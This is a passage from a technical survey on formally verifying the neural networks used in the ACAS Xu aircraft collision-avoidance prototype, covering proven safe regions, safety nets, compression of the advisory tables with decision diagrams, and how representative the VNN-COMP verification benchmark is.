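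The weak right turn at second 8 could be an error in copying the score table, or the table might contain it too. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, but the search could in principle run on the table itself, since it needs only a way to look up the advisory in each rounded state.

The analysed loop is also simpler than the full system. It omits the online costs and the averaging over several possible states, and including either could change some advisories. It also omits the COC penalty, but that cannot explain the turn at second 8, because the previous advisory was COC. If anything, adding the penalty would have made the networks less likely to end the turn.

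We can conclude even less about the standardized ACAS Xu, which almost certainly uses different tables and also gives vertical advisories. The published version of the paper has a more careful title, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

### Later work

No published reply seems to dispute the collisions, and much of the later work has been about the method. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) develops backward methods for neural controllers in general, covering both linear and nonlinear motion. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) recommends forward analysis for most safety proofs and backward sets for constructing unsafe encounters when a proof fails.

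Rounding works well for ACAS Xu because each network has only five inputs. Sheikhi and Bak warn that the approach may not suit controllers with more inputs.

Bak is now extending this method in a project that runs until July 2028, with about $549,000 from the US National Science Foundation. The project covers closed-loop proofs and ways to repair the controllers, according to Stony Brook University's project description, *CAREER*. One difficulty is that the search has to cut a set into many convex pieces whenever a network gives the required advisory in only some of the set's cells. In a project poster, also titled *CAREER*, Bak (2024) proposes storing non-convex sets directly in a kind of decision diagram, but leaves open how to keep the diagrams small.

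## Checking advisories against proven safe regions

Forward and backward analysis both follow a network through an encounter one second at a time. A third approach first uses the equations of motion, without the network, to prove in which states an advisory will keep the aircraft apart if the pilot follows it. These states make up the advisory's safe region. A verifier then only has to check that the network never gives an advisory outside that advisory's safe region. This is an open-loop property, but combined with the proof about the aircraft's motion, it guarantees the safety of whole encounters.

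### A safe region worked out by hand

Suppose the ownship is flying level and the system advises a climb of at least 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). The pilot responds at once, accelerating upward at no less than 8 feet per second squared until the ownship reaches that climb rate. The designers of ACAS X assume this minimum acceleration, which is about a quarter of gravity. The intruder starts h feet above the ownship and climbs steadily at 10 feet per second.

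A pilot who does the bare minimum reaches the required speed after 25/8 = 3.1 seconds, by which time the ownship has climbed 25²/(2 × 8) = 39 feet. From then on, its height after t seconds is 25t − 39, while the intruder's is h + 10t. If the aircraft lose horizontal separation after τ seconds, the ownship must be more than 100 feet above the intruder by then:

25τ − 39 − (h + 10τ) > 100

This simplifies to h < 15τ − 139, for any τ of at least 3.1 seconds. Checking that one moment is enough, because afterwards the ownship rises 15 feet per second relative to the intruder. A pilot who climbs harder than required ends up further above the intruder, so the inequality covers every flight path that complies with the advisory.

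For τ = 10, a climb avoids an NMAC if the intruder starts no more than 11 feet above the ownship. If they start at the same altitude, after ten seconds the ownship will have climbed 211 feet and the intruder 100. If the intruder starts 50 feet higher, it will end up 61 feet below the ownship, which is an NMAC. Descending at the same rate would have put the aircraft 361 feet apart, so a climb advisory in that state is an avoidable mistake.

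A delayed pilot response shrinks the region considerably. Suppose the pilot takes one second to react and, in the worst case, spends it accelerating downward at 8 feet per second squared. The ownship then reaches only 153 feet after ten seconds, and the climb is safe only if the intruder starts more than 47 feet below.

### The proofs for ACAS X

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, derived such regions for the vertical advisories of ACAS X and proved them correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their basic model is a loop:

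1. The system keeps the current advisory or chooses a new one whose safe region contains the current state.
2. The pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory.
3. The aircraft fly on for any length of time, and the loop starts again.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the state lies in the safe region of the current advisory. No state in that region is an NMAC, so the aircraft stay apart however often the loop repeats. The required speeds and accelerations appear as symbols in the proof, so changing their values doesn't require a new one.

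The model assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the intruder's vertical speed is constant. Jeannin and colleagues showed that every such encounter can be treated as head-on with a smaller NMAC radius. For instance, if the two courses pass 300 feet apart, the radius shrinks from 500 feet to √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet.

In the first version of this work, published in 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the regions with the ACAS X tables of July 2014. They checked 4,461,600 head-on states in which the system had not yet given an advisory. The tables' choice fell outside its safe region in 44,306 of them, or 1.0% (the paper gives 1.2%). In 11,524 of these states it was too late for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been safe.

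In one of those states, the ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second, and an intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 25 feet per second. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will be within 500 feet horizontally from second 17.5 to second 22.5. If the ownship keeps climbing, it will be 415 feet above the intruder at second 17.5. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot responds by levelling off, the ownship rises only another 68 feet. The intruder is then 94 feet above it at second 17.5 and passes through its altitude about four seconds later.

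The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour in simulations and was working on a fix. The comparison also left out any correction the table might have made to the advisory before the aircraft met.

### Advisories that the system can still correct

The 2016 comparison used a newer version of the tables with 648 billion states and took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines. The previous advisory was COC in 196 billion of these states. In about 15 billion of those, the table's advisory was unsafe even though a safe one existed. The designers regarded many of these cases as false alarms, because ACAS X starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot and strengthens it only if necessary.

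Jeannin and colleagues therefore define a weaker standard. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. They test this by calculating the lowest and highest paths the ownship could take before the next advisory takes effect. For a climb advisory, they then check whether the strongest climb from the lowest path, or the strongest descent from the highest, would avoid the intruder.

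In the example worked by hand, climbing is unsafe but safeable when the intruder starts 50 feet above the ownship. Even if the pilot climbs hard for one second, a strong descent from then on puts the ownship more than 300 feet below the intruder by the ten-second mark.

By this standard, the number of bad advisories fell to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14% of all states), depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. In one bad case, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, and closing at only 90 feet per second. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. Even the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to get clear. An immediate climb would have worked, but a later reversal would take effect too late.

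The proof for the weaker standard shows that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory is safeable, but Jeannin and colleagues did not formally prove that the system can always find another safeable advisory when it needs one. The comparison also covers only the grid points of the tables, while ACAS X interpolates between them. An advisory outside its region isn't necessarily dangerous, because the proofs show only that the conditions are sufficient for safety.

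### Straight edges for Reluplex

A neural network has no grid, so a verifier has to check every point in a region. But the boundaries of the safeable regions are partly parabolas, and Reluplex accepts only linear inequalities. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, made three changes so that Reluplex could check nine VerticalCAS networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 nodes:

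- The networks don't receive the horizontal closing speed, so the regions assume the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation once they have lost it.
- The boundaries depend on the ownship's climb rate. The range of climb rates was split into 100 intervals of 2 feet per second, and each interval uses the worst rate in it.
- Short line segments replace the curves. They always err towards calling too many states unsafe.

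Each query covers a thin slice of states in which one advisory is not safeable but another is, and checks whether the network ever gives the unsafeable one. Reluplex answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper gives 9.14%). One state with an unsafeable advisory is enough to produce a counterexample, so the share of such states could be much smaller.

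The advisory was COC in 2,605 of the counterexamples, about two thirds. In one example, the network outputs COC although a collision is imminent. Julian and colleagues do not report the same check on the score table, so it is unclear how many of these errors come from the table.

Some of the other counterexamples come from the requirement itself. When an intruder is almost level with the ownship, the ownship should climb if the intruder is slightly below it and descend if the intruder is slightly above. As the aircraft get closer, the regions where each advisory is unsafe grow until they meet at a single point. The network would have to switch advisories exactly at that point, which no approximation can be expected to do. Julian and colleagues propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network some room to switch. They had not yet established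 whether this weaker check would still guarantee safety.

Shorter line segments would not solve this problem. Reducing their length from 2 seconds to an eighth of a second hardly changed the number of counterexamples.

### Checking the curved regions directly

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to use the original curves. They proved that if a network always chooses an advisory that the KeYmaera X model allows, the network inherits the model's guarantee for unlimited time. Their tool, N³V, searches for violations in three steps:

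1. It puts straight-line bounds around each curve and divides the problem into linear queries. For one network, a simple division could have produced 39 trillion cases, but N³V needed about 19,000 queries.
2. An existing verifier, nnenum, finds every region where the network might violate a query.
3. Within each of these regions the network is a single linear formula. An exact solver compares it with the original curves and discards false alarms.

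The last step makes the method complete. It also takes much less computation than giving the solver the whole network, because the solver handles only the few inputs instead of all 270 nodes.

Teuber and colleagues checked eight VerticalCAS networks against the first, stricter kind of safe region, for an intruder in level flight and τ between 6 and 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
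|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

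The times for the unsafe networks are for finding every violation. Finding the first violation took between 2 and 83 minutes. The "do not climb" network required the exact solver because the straight-line bounds alone produced false counterexamples.

The check covers only states in which the previous advisory is still safe. A counterexample therefore means the network replaced a safe advisory with an unsafe one. In one case, the network changes the ownship's advisory from climb to descend, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

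The two positive results are limited in scope. The analysis leaves out COC, which was the most common bad advisory in the Reluplex study. Also, as soon as the "do not climb" network orders a descent, the system switches to one of the six networks that failed. The proofs therefore cover an encounter only while the system stays with the two safe networks. A partial search found counterexamples on those two as well when the intruder was climbing or descending.

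### Compared with reachability analysis

Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of smaller VerticalCAS networks also covered unlimited time, once its set of reachable cells stopped changing. It included COC and allowed later advisories to correct earlier ones. A safe-region check can fail a network that keeps the aircraft apart, because it can reject an advisory that the system would have corrected in time or one given in a state that no encounter reaches.

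The main advantage of safe regions is that developers can reuse the proof about motion. After retraining a network, they repeat only the open-loop check, whereas they would have to restart a forward analysis. The check also avoids the errors that build up when an analysis follows sets of states from step to step. Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with four closed-loop tools on a simple car-following problem. The only one of the four that proved anything took 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the states were safe for a tenth of a second. N³V took 124 seconds to prove a retrained network safe for unlimited time over almost the whole range.

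*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* combines the two approaches. It uses reachability analysis to find the critical states, where the choice of advisory determines whether the aircraft will be safe later, and then checks the network only in those states.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the two aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game and proves conditions under which the ownship can avoid a collision whatever the intruder does within set limits.

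The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the approach to rounding errors by modelling them as an opponent that disturbs the controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same approach to cars. It proves a highway driving model free of collisions for trips of any length, then reports numerous counterexamples that point to problems in the simulator used for training.

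Finding the region is often the hardest part. The vertical regions were manageable because the equations of motion have simple solutions. KeYmaera X can also handle equations without such solutions, but then someone has to find a suitable invariant. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that a gliding drone's motion is too complex for current tools of this kind. Language models may take over some of this work, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) already uses them to propose control strategies for such proofs.

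None of these studies covers the turns that the 45 prototype networks advise. The equations for a turn contain sines and cosines. N³V accepts only polynomials, so it could not check the resulting regions without a further approximation.

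## Safety nets and exact compression of the tables

A network that copies its table imperfectly can still be part of a reliable system if entries from the table replace it wherever it might be wrong. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed such a system for the horizontal logic. They treat the standardized table as the specification, so they don't need a list of properties like the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote. They only need to show that the network gives the table's advisories. Before flight, they do the following:

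1. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. A verifier works out which advisories the network can give anywhere in the box.
4. If all of these are on the table's list, the box passes. If not, the box and its table entries go into a store, the safety net.

In flight, the system uses the table entries if the current state lies in a stored box, and otherwise runs the network. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues later built a certification argument for ACAS Xu on this work in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022).

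### One box worked through

Suppose τ = 0, the previous advisory was COC, and a box covers oncoming intruders 4,000 to 5,000 feet away and 10 to 20 degrees to the left. The box also spans a range of intruder headings, so it has eight corners. The table advises strong right at six of them and weak right at the other two. The network may therefore give either advisory anywhere in the box, but no others.

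Damour and colleagues start with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that computes limits on the network's scores. The limits below are invented, and the lowest score is best.

| Advisory | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 28 | 70 |
| Weak left | 55 | 95 |
| Weak right | 20 | 45 |
| Strong left | 50 | 90 |
| Strong right | 10 | 30 |

Strong right never scores above 30, so neither left turn can be the best advisory. But these limits don't rule out COC, which might score 28 at a point where strong right scores 30 and weak right 45. This may be a false alarm, because DeepPoly overestimates the range of each score. An exact verifier, Reluplex or Planet, therefore searches the box for an input where COC really has the lowest score. The box passes if there is no such input, and otherwise the whole box goes into the safety net.

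A box can pass even if the network doesn't match the table exactly. The network might output weak right at a corner where the table has strong right, and only the check of a neighbouring box that shares this corner could reveal the difference. But in 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so a pass means the network always gives that advisory.

### What the first safety net covered

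Damour and colleagues built their safety net for τ = 0 only, with the ownship flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414, which left 304,000 boxes. For each of three network designs, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact verifiers another 48 to 63 hours. The two designs they selected agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states, according to Christensen and colleagues.

Damour and colleagues argue that the fixed speeds usually represent the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories. But many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship and a much faster intruder, a combination that this safety net doesn't cover. Using 12 values for each speed multiplies the number of boxes by 11 × 11 = 121, to 36.784 million for τ = 0. The paper prints this number as 36,784 million, apparently because of a decimal comma.

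The table was also hard to learn. Below 5,000 feet, its costs jump from 0 to 15,000 over a short distance. After a turn, the cost of COC rises by another 4,000 in some states, which looks like the COC penalty that Julian and colleagues had removed from their training data. Damour and colleagues kept it and looked for a network design that could still learn the table. These costs are far larger than the range of about 374 points implied by the prototype networks' scaling factors, which is further evidence that the prototypes learned from a different table.

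### How large the first safety net was

Two 2026 papers give very different sizes for this kind of system. Christensen and colleagues report 122 to 218 MB for the networks and 162 and 39 kB for the safety nets. Boniol and colleagues report at least 65 MB for each table. They took this figure from Arthur Clavière's 2023 thesis, not from the 2021 paper, and it applies when one table variable is fixed.

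The 122 MB figure is hard to explain, because it refers to networks with the same layers as the 45 released ones, which total only 2.4 MB. The 2021 paper's figure of 150 MB for the released networks must be wrong too. Slides by one of its co-authors, Pagetti (2023), put the networks at 3 MB.

Damour and colleagues count 24 bytes for each box stored in the safety net, enough for the three coordinates of two opposite corners. They calculate a size of 974 kB for the networks of Katz and colleagues, or about 40,600 boxes (13% of the total), and about 4 kB for each of their own two designs, or about 170 boxes. The 24 bytes don't include the table entries. Storing five two-byte scores at each of a box's eight corners would add 80 bytes per box, bringing the total for 170 boxes to about 18 kB.

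The original work therefore supports a size of 2 to 3 MB for a full set of networks, plus a safety net of some kilobytes of table entries for one value of τ and one pair of speeds. It doesn't show how large the safety net would be for the whole table.

### Safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

Christensen and colleagues built complete safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and published the code. They replaced the verifier with a simpler check, running each network on every grid point of its table and storing the points where it gives the wrong advisory. In flight, the system first rounds the current state to the nearest grid point, so the network only receives inputs that the developers have checked.

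They compared 120 designs, combining three activation functions, four depths, five widths and two kinds of output. They trained each design five times for each of the 49 networks. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes needed the smallest safety nets. ReLU did better than the newer LeakyReLU and GELU, possibly because its sharp kinks suit the abrupt borders between advisories.

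Small networks trained only to name the best advisory typically left at least ten times fewer errors than networks trained to reproduce the scores. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they trained only one design to name the best advisory, and it was much wider. The final networks name the best advisory, so they do not provide usable scores.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
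| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| States in the safety net | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VerticalCAS result is surprising because, in the comparison of designs, its networks typically had error rates 10 to 100 times lower than the HorizontalCAS networks. But that comparison used medians, while the table gives averages, so one or two poor networks out of nine would be enough to explain the discrepancy.

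The VerticalCAS safety net is also larger than it needs to be. It uses about 280 bytes per state, mostly overhead from the search structure. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a plain format with 17 bytes per state would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the ACAS Xu tables need, but the tables they compressed are much smaller. HorizontalCAS has 2.15 million states, so a list of the best advisory in each state, at one byte per state, would take only 2.1 MiB. The same list for VerticalCAS would take 35 MiB. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding safety nets and just as accurate, and they need no network. In the plain format, the VerticalCAS safety net would be smaller than its list, but the HorizontalCAS networks alone are larger than theirs.

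The experiment therefore shows that the method works, but not that it saves memory. A saving is more plausible for the full standard, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of ACAS Xu that would get its own network has about 1.2 billion states. They caution that the full system would also need a considerably larger safety net.

### Agreement at grid points and over boxes

Damour and colleagues check every state inside a box, while Christensen and colleagues check only the corners and round each state to the nearest corner before the network receives it. Without rounding, the corner check would mean little, because the network could do anything between grid points. With rounding, it gives a tighter guarantee than checking the whole box, because each state gets exactly the table's advisory at the nearest corner rather than its advisory at any one of the corners.

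Checking grid points also takes much less computation, but rounding discards information. The angles in HorizontalCAS are nine degrees apart, so at a distance of 40,000 feet the system can misplace the intruder sideways by more than 3,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the original implementations instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring grid points, and leave an extension to the whole continuous range for later work.

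### Decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues compress the advisories with binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. These diagrams are flow charts of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts appear only once.

A tiny table with 16 states shows how this saves space. The intruder is near or far, fast or slow, and in one of four directions: far left, slightly left, slightly right or far right. The advisory is to turn if the intruder is slightly to one side and either near or fast, and COC otherwise. The directions, from left to right, have the Gray codes 00, 01, 11 and 10, in which neighbouring values differ by only one bit. Only the codes for slightly left and slightly right end in 1, so three tests (of that bit, distance and speed) can replace the 16 entries.

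| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the intruder near? | Go to test 3 | Go to test 2 |
| 2. Is it fast? | Go to test 3 | COC |
| 3. Does the direction code end in 1? | Turn | COC |

An ordinary decision tree would need two copies of test 3, one for near intruders and one for intruders that are far away but fast. The order also matters, because checking the direction between the other two tests would take four tests instead of three. If the directions were numbered in ordinary binary, the dangerous ones would be 01 and 10, and even the best order would need five tests.

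The real tables work the same way on a larger scale. Each combination of τ, distance, angles and speeds becomes a 30-bit code, and each previous advisory has its own set of diagrams. Boniol and colleagues build one diagram for each of the five advisories, which is true in exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. They then leave out the largest diagram, because if the other four are all false, the table must give the fifth advisory. Finding an advisory therefore takes at most 4 × 30 = 120 single-bit tests, not counting the bits that select a diagram.

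Software searches for a good order of the bits. For the table whose previous advisory is strong right, it reduced the number of tests in the diagram from 902,180 to 483,638. It put the bits for τ last. Boniol and colleagues take this to mean that τ has little influence on the advisory, and they question whether splitting the networks by τ was the best choice.

They converted the finished diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry of the tables. Each compiled diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for the table it replaces, and all five together take 11.9 MB.

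Part of the reduction in size comes from leaving out the scores. The table stores five two-byte scores for each state. A table with only the best advisory, at one byte per state, would take about 94 MB, and the diagrams are still 34 to 52 times smaller than that.

### Speed

Boniol and colleagues timed the largest diagram and the networks on ten million random states. The times below are in microseconds.

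| Platform | Network, average | Network, worst | Diagram, average | Diagram, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
| FPGA | – | – | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The middle four platforms are small embedded computers. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. On average, the diagrams were faster on every platform where both ran, by a factor of 25 to 70 on the embedded boards. The original table averaged 123 microseconds on the desktop and didn't fit on the boards.

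Some of the network times look wrong. The fastest run on the desktop took 9 nanoseconds, far too little for the roughly 13,000 multiplications a network requires. If some runs ended early, the true averages are higher and the diagrams' advantage is larger. The worst times on ordinary processors probably include interruptions by other software, since 120 simple tests can't take 2.6 milliseconds. On the FPGA, which has no such interruptions, the worst time was close to the average.

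Speed doesn't rule out the networks, though. Even on the slowest board, 500 evaluations at the average time would take about a quarter of the one second between advisories. Christensen and colleagues measured 20 microseconds per advisory for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS on a workstation processor, but they did not test avionics hardware.

### What the system loses without scores

The diagrams show which advisory is best but not by how much, so they can't be used to choose a single advisory for several intruders. Suppose one intruder is on the left and another on the right. For the left intruder, strong right costs 5, strong left 60 and COC 20. For the right intruder, strong left costs 5, strong right 60 and COC 20. Adding the costs gives 65 for either turn and 40 for COC, so the best choice is to fly straight on between them. The diagrams would return only "strong right" for the left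 intruder and "strong left" for the right one.

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The same loss would also prevent the system from averaging the scores over several possible states when the sensors are noisy, and designers from adjusting its behaviour with online costs. The final networks of Christensen and colleagues have the same problem.

| Design | Size | Match with the table's advisories | Scores |
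|---|---|---|---|
| Five original tables | 4.7 GB | Exact | Exact |
| 45 networks alone | 2.4 MB | Not guaranteed | Approximate |
| Damour and colleagues' safety net | 2–3 MB of networks, plus a safety net of unknown full size | One of the corner advisories in every box | Approximate outside the safety net |
| Christensen and colleagues' safety net for HorizontalCAS | 4.76 MiB, for a much smaller table | Exact at every grid point | None |
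| Five decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | Exact at every grid point | None |

The safety net doesn't guarantee the scores, even where networks keep them, because Damour and colleagues check only which advisory is best in each box. With two intruders, both boxes could pass this check while the sum of the network's scores favours a different advisory from the table's.

### Whether the system still needs a network

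Julian and colleagues turned to networks because the table did not fit into 120 MB. That reason no longer holds for a single intruder at a precisely known position, because the diagrams need a tenth of that space and reproduce every advisory exactly. The released networks agree with these tables on only 57–70% of turns.

However, the full system needs scores, and none of these designs compresses them exactly. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding scores would make the diagrams much larger. They suggest saving space by separately handling the large regions where the advisory is always COC, but they have not tried this. For now, only networks trained on the scores provide all five of them in a few megabytes.

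In Julian and colleagues' simulations, networks also sometimes alerted earlier than the table. A safety net loses much of this benefit because it treats any advisory the table doesn't allow as an error, even one that would have kept the aircraft further apart.

More memory might not end the need for compression. Christensen and colleagues report that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, which is still too little for the five tables. Julian and colleagues expected that avionics with more storage would let networks represent a larger and more complex policy. Decision diagrams might not stay small for such a policy, because their size depends on how regular the regions for each advisory are.

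## How representative the benchmark is

The best verifiers now solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the competition's limit of 116 seconds each, although Reluplex ran for days on some of the same queries. Whether this progress extends to other networks depends on how much those networks resemble the 45 prototypes.

### Five inputs

The small number of inputs to an ACAS Xu network, five, matters even more than its small number of ReLU nodes, 300, because it lets a verifier divide an input region into small boxes. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes NeuralSAT, a verifier that splits inputs this way for small problems, and gives ACAS Xu as the example. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT also splits the inputs of small networks but splits on ReLU phases for large ones. A verifier can therefore succeed on ACAS Xu with a technique that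 is of little use on an image with thousands of inputs.

The 2026 competition shows how much this affects the ranking. The table gives the share of instances that each of seven tools solved, according to Ladner and colleagues. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are sets of small photographs, and their instances test local robustness.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | CIFAR-100 (3,072 inputs) | TinyImageNet (9,408 inputs) |
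|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Vibecheck | 100% | 79% | 89% |
| PyRAT | 100% | 59.5% | 55% |
| CORA | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| NeuralSAT | 98.4% | 68.5% | 68% |
| Bright | 96.2% | 61% | 70% |
| NNV | 95.2% | 52.5% | 45% |

Less than five percentage points separate the seven tools on ACAS Xu. PyRAT shares first place there but falls behind NeuralSAT and Bright on both image sets. CORA solved all but two ACAS Xu instances and none of the 400 image instances. (Its developers entered it for both image sets, and the published results leave out a tool only if it timed out on every instance.)

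SobolBox is a more extreme case, because it doesn't prove anything. It runs the network on sample points, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found rule out a violation. On the 186 ACAS Xu instances, it gave 157 right answers and no wrong ones. It identified 115 of the 139 properties that hold. On another set, whose networks have 792 inputs, it identified none of 64. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so samples can cover a region fairly densely, which probably explains much of the difference.

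*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar reversal for properties that compare several runs of a network. Its method, SABRE, solved 67 instances on ACAS Xu, while two alternatives solved 9 and 12. On CIFAR images, the alternatives solved 31 and 28, and SABRE solved fewer than either. SABRE again solved the most on three other image sets, so its lead on ACAS Xu carried over to some image networks but not all.

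A large network can be easy to verify if it has few inputs. One set in the 2026 competition contains a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. An image generator feeds the controller, and the combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, but any proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. Another benchmark set tests the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, and Ladner and colleagues list its network as having six inputs and 275 parameters. PyRAT solved 8 of the 80 instances and NNV solved 9. Some of the failures may be due to the time limit, which was under 30 seconds, compared with 116 for ACAS Xu. Even so, a high score on ACAS Xu evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on small controllers in general.

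### One family of networks

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) points out that all 45 networks have the same architecture and imitate the same early version of the ACAS Xu logic. They also came from a single training effort. Counting their 186 instances as independent trials therefore exaggerates the evidence they provide.

The verification results show how similar the networks are. Property 1 holds on all 45, and properties 3 and 4 each hold on all but the same three. Property 2 fails on 39 in the 2026 results, 34 of them among the 36 networks for which Katz and colleagues wrote it and five among the other nine. Guessing the most common answer for each of these four properties would get 168 of the 180 instances right.

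The instances have also been public since 2017, so developers can adjust their tools to them. Li and colleagues chose the settings for their probabilistic method by trying combinations on N₁,₆ with property 2. They then reported results for property 2 on nine networks, including N₁,₆. That is a reasonable way to configure a tool, but the results don't show how well it would do on a network its developers had never seen.

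Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) write in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that teams were allowed to tune their tools for each benchmark, and in practice for each network. They argue that this tuning makes running a new tool on an old benchmark meaningless as a measure of progress. From 2022 the competition required benchmark proposers to generate random instances, but the ten ACAS Xu properties are fixed. ACAS Xu was included but unscored that year, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). The report doesn't explain why, though the new rule may have been a reason. ACAS Xu has since returned to the scored benchmarks.

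However, a tool can do well without tuning. NeuralSAT solved 183 of the 186 instances, and its developers say they use no benchmark-specific settings.

### Whether the instances are too easy

Brix and colleagues advise people proposing benchmarks to avoid those that no tool can solve and those that every tool can solve completely. They describe an image set left over from 2020 as a very insensitive measure of further progress because few of its instances remained unsolved. By 2023, ACAS Xu had no unsolved instances. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* lists an answer for all 186, while half of the 144 instances in one of the paper's image sets had no known answer.

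ACAS Xu still separates the best verifiers from weaker ones, although it no longer separates the best from one another. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting the problem. Its developer considers a benchmark largely solved if this method solves almost every instance. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances in a malware detection benchmark but only 92 of 186 in ACAS Xu. N2v, a new tool from an experienced team, solved 118 of the ACAS Xu instances.

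Some researchers build harder problems instead. In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (2020), Xu, Shriver and colleagues objected that no existing benchmarks represented the range of verification problems, and wrote a program to generate more varied benchmarks. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) used that program to generate problems and discarded any that a verifier could solve within a set time.

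*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) makes existing instances harder without changing their answers. Its tool, ReluSplitter, targets stable nodes, which stay in one phase throughout the region. A simple example shows why this can work. If a node's input z always lies between 2 and 6, the node is always active and outputs z. The expression

4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z)

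also equals z, but it contains two nodes that can each be in either phase. The network computes exactly what it did before, while the verifier has more cases to consider.

The 2026 competition used ACAS Xu as one of four sources for a set of harder instances. PyRAT solved 78% of that set, although it had solved every original ACAS Xu instance. The set also includes image networks, so the lower score is not entirely due to the harder ACAS Xu instances.

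### Properties without a specification

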